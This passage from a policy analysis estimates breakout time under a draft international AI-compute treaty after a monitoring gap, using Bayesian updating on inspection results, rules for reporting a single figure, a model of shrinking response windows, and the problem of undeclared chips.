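For the example store this is 117 − 60 = 57 days. Secret work on the registered chips can shorten a later breakout by no more than the length of the gap, because at worst the government in effect started its breakout on the first day of the gap instead of the day the inspectors came back.

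This bound is inferred from the formula rather than taken from a treaty study. It holds for any store size and any chip speed the inspectors assume. If the chips ran at half the assumed speed, reaching the target would take 234 days, and at least 174 would remain after a 60-day gap. In practice the government would save less time, because it would have to restart the hall and shut it down again. If it also moved all the servers to another site and back, leaving 32 days for computing, it would still need 85 more days at the original assumed speed.

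The simplest exception to the bound is that the government may already have reached the target, which is easy if the target is 10^24 FLOP. It could also have reached a larger target if training had become more efficient. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed for a given capability has fallen each year to about a third of its previous level. The draft treaty would restrict research to stop this. If the trend continued for a year anyway, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^25, which the store could perform in 39 days, within the same 60-day gap.

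The government might also have spent the gap on experiments instead of one long training run. If it found a method that needed only a third of the computation, it would have no partly trained model when the inspectors returned, but it would then need only 39 days of training instead of 117. The 78 days saved would be more than the length of the gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would reduce 117 days to 16. Such discoveries are rare, and two months of experiments with 10,000 chips might not produce one. But if they did, the government would still have the knowledge after a recount, just as Iran kept its experience with centrifuges.

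Repeated gaps add up, so two gaps of 60 days would allow 120 days of computing, enough to finish a training run that needs 117. The government would only have to save the partly trained model at the end of the first gap and load it in the second. Re-baselining restarts the record of the chips but does nothing about a model saved elsewhere, so inspectors should add up all the gaps since the agreement began.

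Undeclared chips may also have been used. If 5,000 undeclared H100-equivalents ran alongside the registered ones, together they could do 90 days' worth of the store's work in 60 days, leaving 27 days for the store alone. Undeclared chips could also keep running after the inspectors returned. A thousand of them running for another year would add the equivalent of about 36 days of the whole store's work.

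### What a clean result does to a suspicion

The calculation so far gives a range from 57 to 117 days, or wider if one of the exceptions applies. To say where in that range the truth probably lies, inspectors need to estimate how likely it is that the government used the chips. For a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

P(ran | clean) = p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × c]

Here p is the inspector's estimate, before the examination, of the probability that the chips ran, m is the probability of a clean result if they ran, and c is the probability of a clean result if they stayed off.

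A recount comes out clean in both cases, so a suspicion of 10 per cent stays at 10 per cent.

A wear test, which looks for the slight slowing that use causes, can do better. Suppose it would detect 60 per cent of secret runs and raise a false alarm at 5 per cent of idle stores. The chance of a clean result is then 40 per cent if the chips ran and 95 per cent if they did not:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.5 per cent

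The suspicion falls by more than half if the test raises no alarm. An alarm would raise it to 57 per cent, which leaves a 43 per cent chance that the owner had done nothing. That would justify a closer investigation, but hardly a public accusation.

These error rates are invented, and they could apply only to long runs, because a wear test would almost certainly miss a two-day run. Suppose the inspector's 10 per cent consists of 5 per cent for a run lasting the whole gap and 5 per cent for a two-day run, and that a two-day run gives a clean result as often as an idle store does. After a clean test, the probability of the long run falls to 2.2 per cent, while that of the two-day run rises slightly, to 5.1 per cent. The long run matters more for breakout time, since a two-day run would bring 10^26 FLOP only two days closer. But the test does not settle whether the government broke the 10^24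 limit.

The result also depends on the suspicion that an inspector starts with.

| Suspicion before | After a clean recount | After a clean wear test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 29.6% |

No AI treaty has ever been in force, so there are no past monitoring gaps from which to estimate a starting probability that the chips ran. A rival government might start at 50 per cent and an ally at 2 per cent. Inspectors could avoid taking sides by publishing only the strength of the test. In this example, a clean result is 0.42 times as likely if the chips ran as if they stayed off, and each government could multiply its own starting odds by that ratio.

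### Three ways to report one number

Officials will probably still want a single breakout time. Suppose the stored chips either ran for the whole gap, leaving 57 days to breakout, or stayed off, leaving 117. Suppose also that the inspector initially puts the chance that they ran at 10 per cent. Three plausible rules would produce these figures.

| Rule | After the recount | After a clean wear test |
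|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 57 days | 57 days |
| Average, weighted by probability | 111 days | 114 days |
| Fifth percentile | 57 days | 117 days |

Using the worst case avoids the need to agree on a probability. A government cannot improve the figure by forging a clean record, because the figure does not depend on records. For the same reason, an honest owner gains nothing by opening the hall to further tests. The estimate would be 57 days whether the owner supplied perfect electricity data or refused all questions. The figure is also the worst case only under the stated assumptions, since a second gap or undeclared chips could reduce it to zero.

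The Arms Control Association notes that analysts have often based their breakout estimates for Iran on worst cases. Readers can easily take such a figure for a forecast. American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they included a maximum derived from missing records in an estimate of actual weapons.

The average uses all the evidence and changes smoothly as the suspicion changes. It would suit an inspectorate dividing its staff among hundreds of stores, where errors in both directions would tend to cancel out. For a single store it can mislead, because neither history leads to a breakout time of 111 days. Suppose governments need 90 days to respond to a violation. Going by the average, they have three weeks to spare, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they would be 33 days too late.

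The fifth percentile is the longest breakout time for which the chance that the true time is shorter is no more than 5 per cent. It gives weight to serious possibilities without letting very unlikely ones decide the answer. Its weakness here is that the reported figure jumps when the suspicion of a bad history crosses 5 per cent. The figure is 57 days at a suspicion of 10 per cent, but 117 days at 4.5 per cent. If the wear test caught 54 per cent of secret runs instead of 60, a clean result would leave a suspicion of 5.1 per cent and the reported figure would still be 57 days. Governments would have a strong incentive to argue about those few percentage points.

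The jump occurs partly because the example allows only two histories. If a government that cheated was equally likely to have run the chips for any length of time up to 60 days, the fifth percentile at a 10 per cent suspicion would be 87 days. But under any distribution, the rule does not reflect how bad the outcomes below the cut-off are. After the clean test, a reader who sees only "117 days" would not know that there was still nearly a one-in-twenty chance that the breakout time was 57 days.

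A government that knows how long it needs to respond can ask the more useful question of how likely it is to have that long. If it needs 90 days, the probability is 90 per cent after the recount and 95.5 per cent after the clean wear test. The inspectors would still have to explain where the 10 per cent came from, but their report would bear directly on the government's decision.

### A response window that shrinks

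The time available for a response may also change while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, that both pause development of more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover the violation and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, this response window is 12 months. It is longer than the six-month lead because the follower had been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to pick up as it draws level.

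Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model their computing capacity doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. The window shrinks to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although the leader is as far ahead as before.

Gan then works out how much monitoring the two countries would need, and whether they would pay for it. If monitoring produces an average of r findings a month about a violation, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is

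1 − e^(−r × w)

With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 per cent chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating, because a government that is caught ends up in a race it would have preferred to avoid. As the window shrinks, the countries have to pay for more findings a month to keep the chance at 32 per cent. Once the window is shorter than 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement.

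A monitoring gap would bring this date forward. Gan does not model a lapse, but the formula suggests its effect. If the follower began its breakout on the first day of a two-month gap, monitoring could not produce a finding until the gap ended, so the useful window would be two months shorter. The effect on deterrence is the same as that of a two-month delay in responding, for which Gan calculates that the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 10.9. A government that can expel inspectors at any time can choose when the gap begins.

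These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs rather than measuring them. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the final date from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling it means the countries would never agree. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in the main example a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The finding that the same capability lead amounts to less time if computing capacity grows during a pause is more dependable than the dates.

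The bound on secret work has a similar weakness. It stays at 60 days for a 60-day gap, but a larger store can do more computing in that time. If the example store doubled every six months, it would hold 40,000 H100-equivalents after a year and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A 60-day gap would then be long enough to complete the run twice. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council cap annual chip production, partly to stop governments from building up the capacity for a fast breakout.

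### Building in a margin

To allow for uncertainty, one 2026 proposal for an AI pause, modelled on the Iran deal, would set restrictions so that the estimated breakout time was two to three years, in the hope that the true figure would be at least one. The margin is wide because AI models help researchers build their successors, so progress may accelerate in ways that are hard to predict. If the true breakout time turned out to be a third of the estimate, governments would still have a year with an estimate of three years, but only four months with an estimate of one.

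A longer breakout time also makes a lapse less important. A sixty-day lapse is about half of a 117-day breakout time, but only 5 or 6 per cent of a three-year one.

Limits on chips alone could hardly provide that much time. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least three years, a government could have no more than about 1,070 H100-equivalents in total, or about 3,200 for it to take at least one year. A single large data centre can hold more than 100,000. The proposal therefore also includes destroying some of the most capable existing models, so that a violator would start further back. That would work only if every copy was destroyed, and someone could make another copy during a lapse in monitoring.

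A wide margin protects governments if they misjudge how fast a violator could train a forbidden model. It helps less if the violator already trained the model during the monitoring gap, because its breakout time is then zero under any set of restrictions.

### The chips outside the count

The one-year estimate for Iran left out undeclared plants, although American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret sites if it decided to build a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. A breakout estimate for one chip store also leaves out undeclared sites.

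Gan applies the model to Plan A, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its computing capacity, inspectors count the chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters. The AI Futures Project estimates that as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power might be outside monitoring, the optimistic end of its range.

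Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Even one-thousandth of 20.2 million is about 20,000 chips, twice as many as in the example store. If each was about as fast as an H100, in a year they could do 12 times as much computing as the store could in its 60-day gap. They would probably belong to many owners, but a government that controlled only a tenth of them could match the store's 60 days of computing in about ten months.

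Inspectors could therefore work hard to narrow the range for one store while undeclared chips elsewhere remained a larger source of doubt. The two problems also interact, because undeclared chips that are too few for a large training run might be enough to finish one that began on registered chips during a gap. An estimate should state how many undeclared chips it assumes, even if the number is zero.

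Critics of Plan A have raised doubts that better counting would not remove. Even if inspectors made training a thousand times slower, the benefit would depend on how quickly algorithms improved in the meantime, and AI companies do not publish the rates they see internally. Critics also object that whoever receives the results has to decide whether a discrepancy is a bookkeeping error or the first sign of a secret project. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project itself imagines, monitoring works but officials explain the warning away.

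The reporting rules also let officials choose the number that suits their purpose. After a gap, an official who wants to reassure the public can quote the average, and one who wants a confrontation can quote the worst case, without saying anything false. Treaty parties would have less room to do this if they agreed on the reporting rule and the acceptable error rates for each test before anyone knew whose store would have the first gap.
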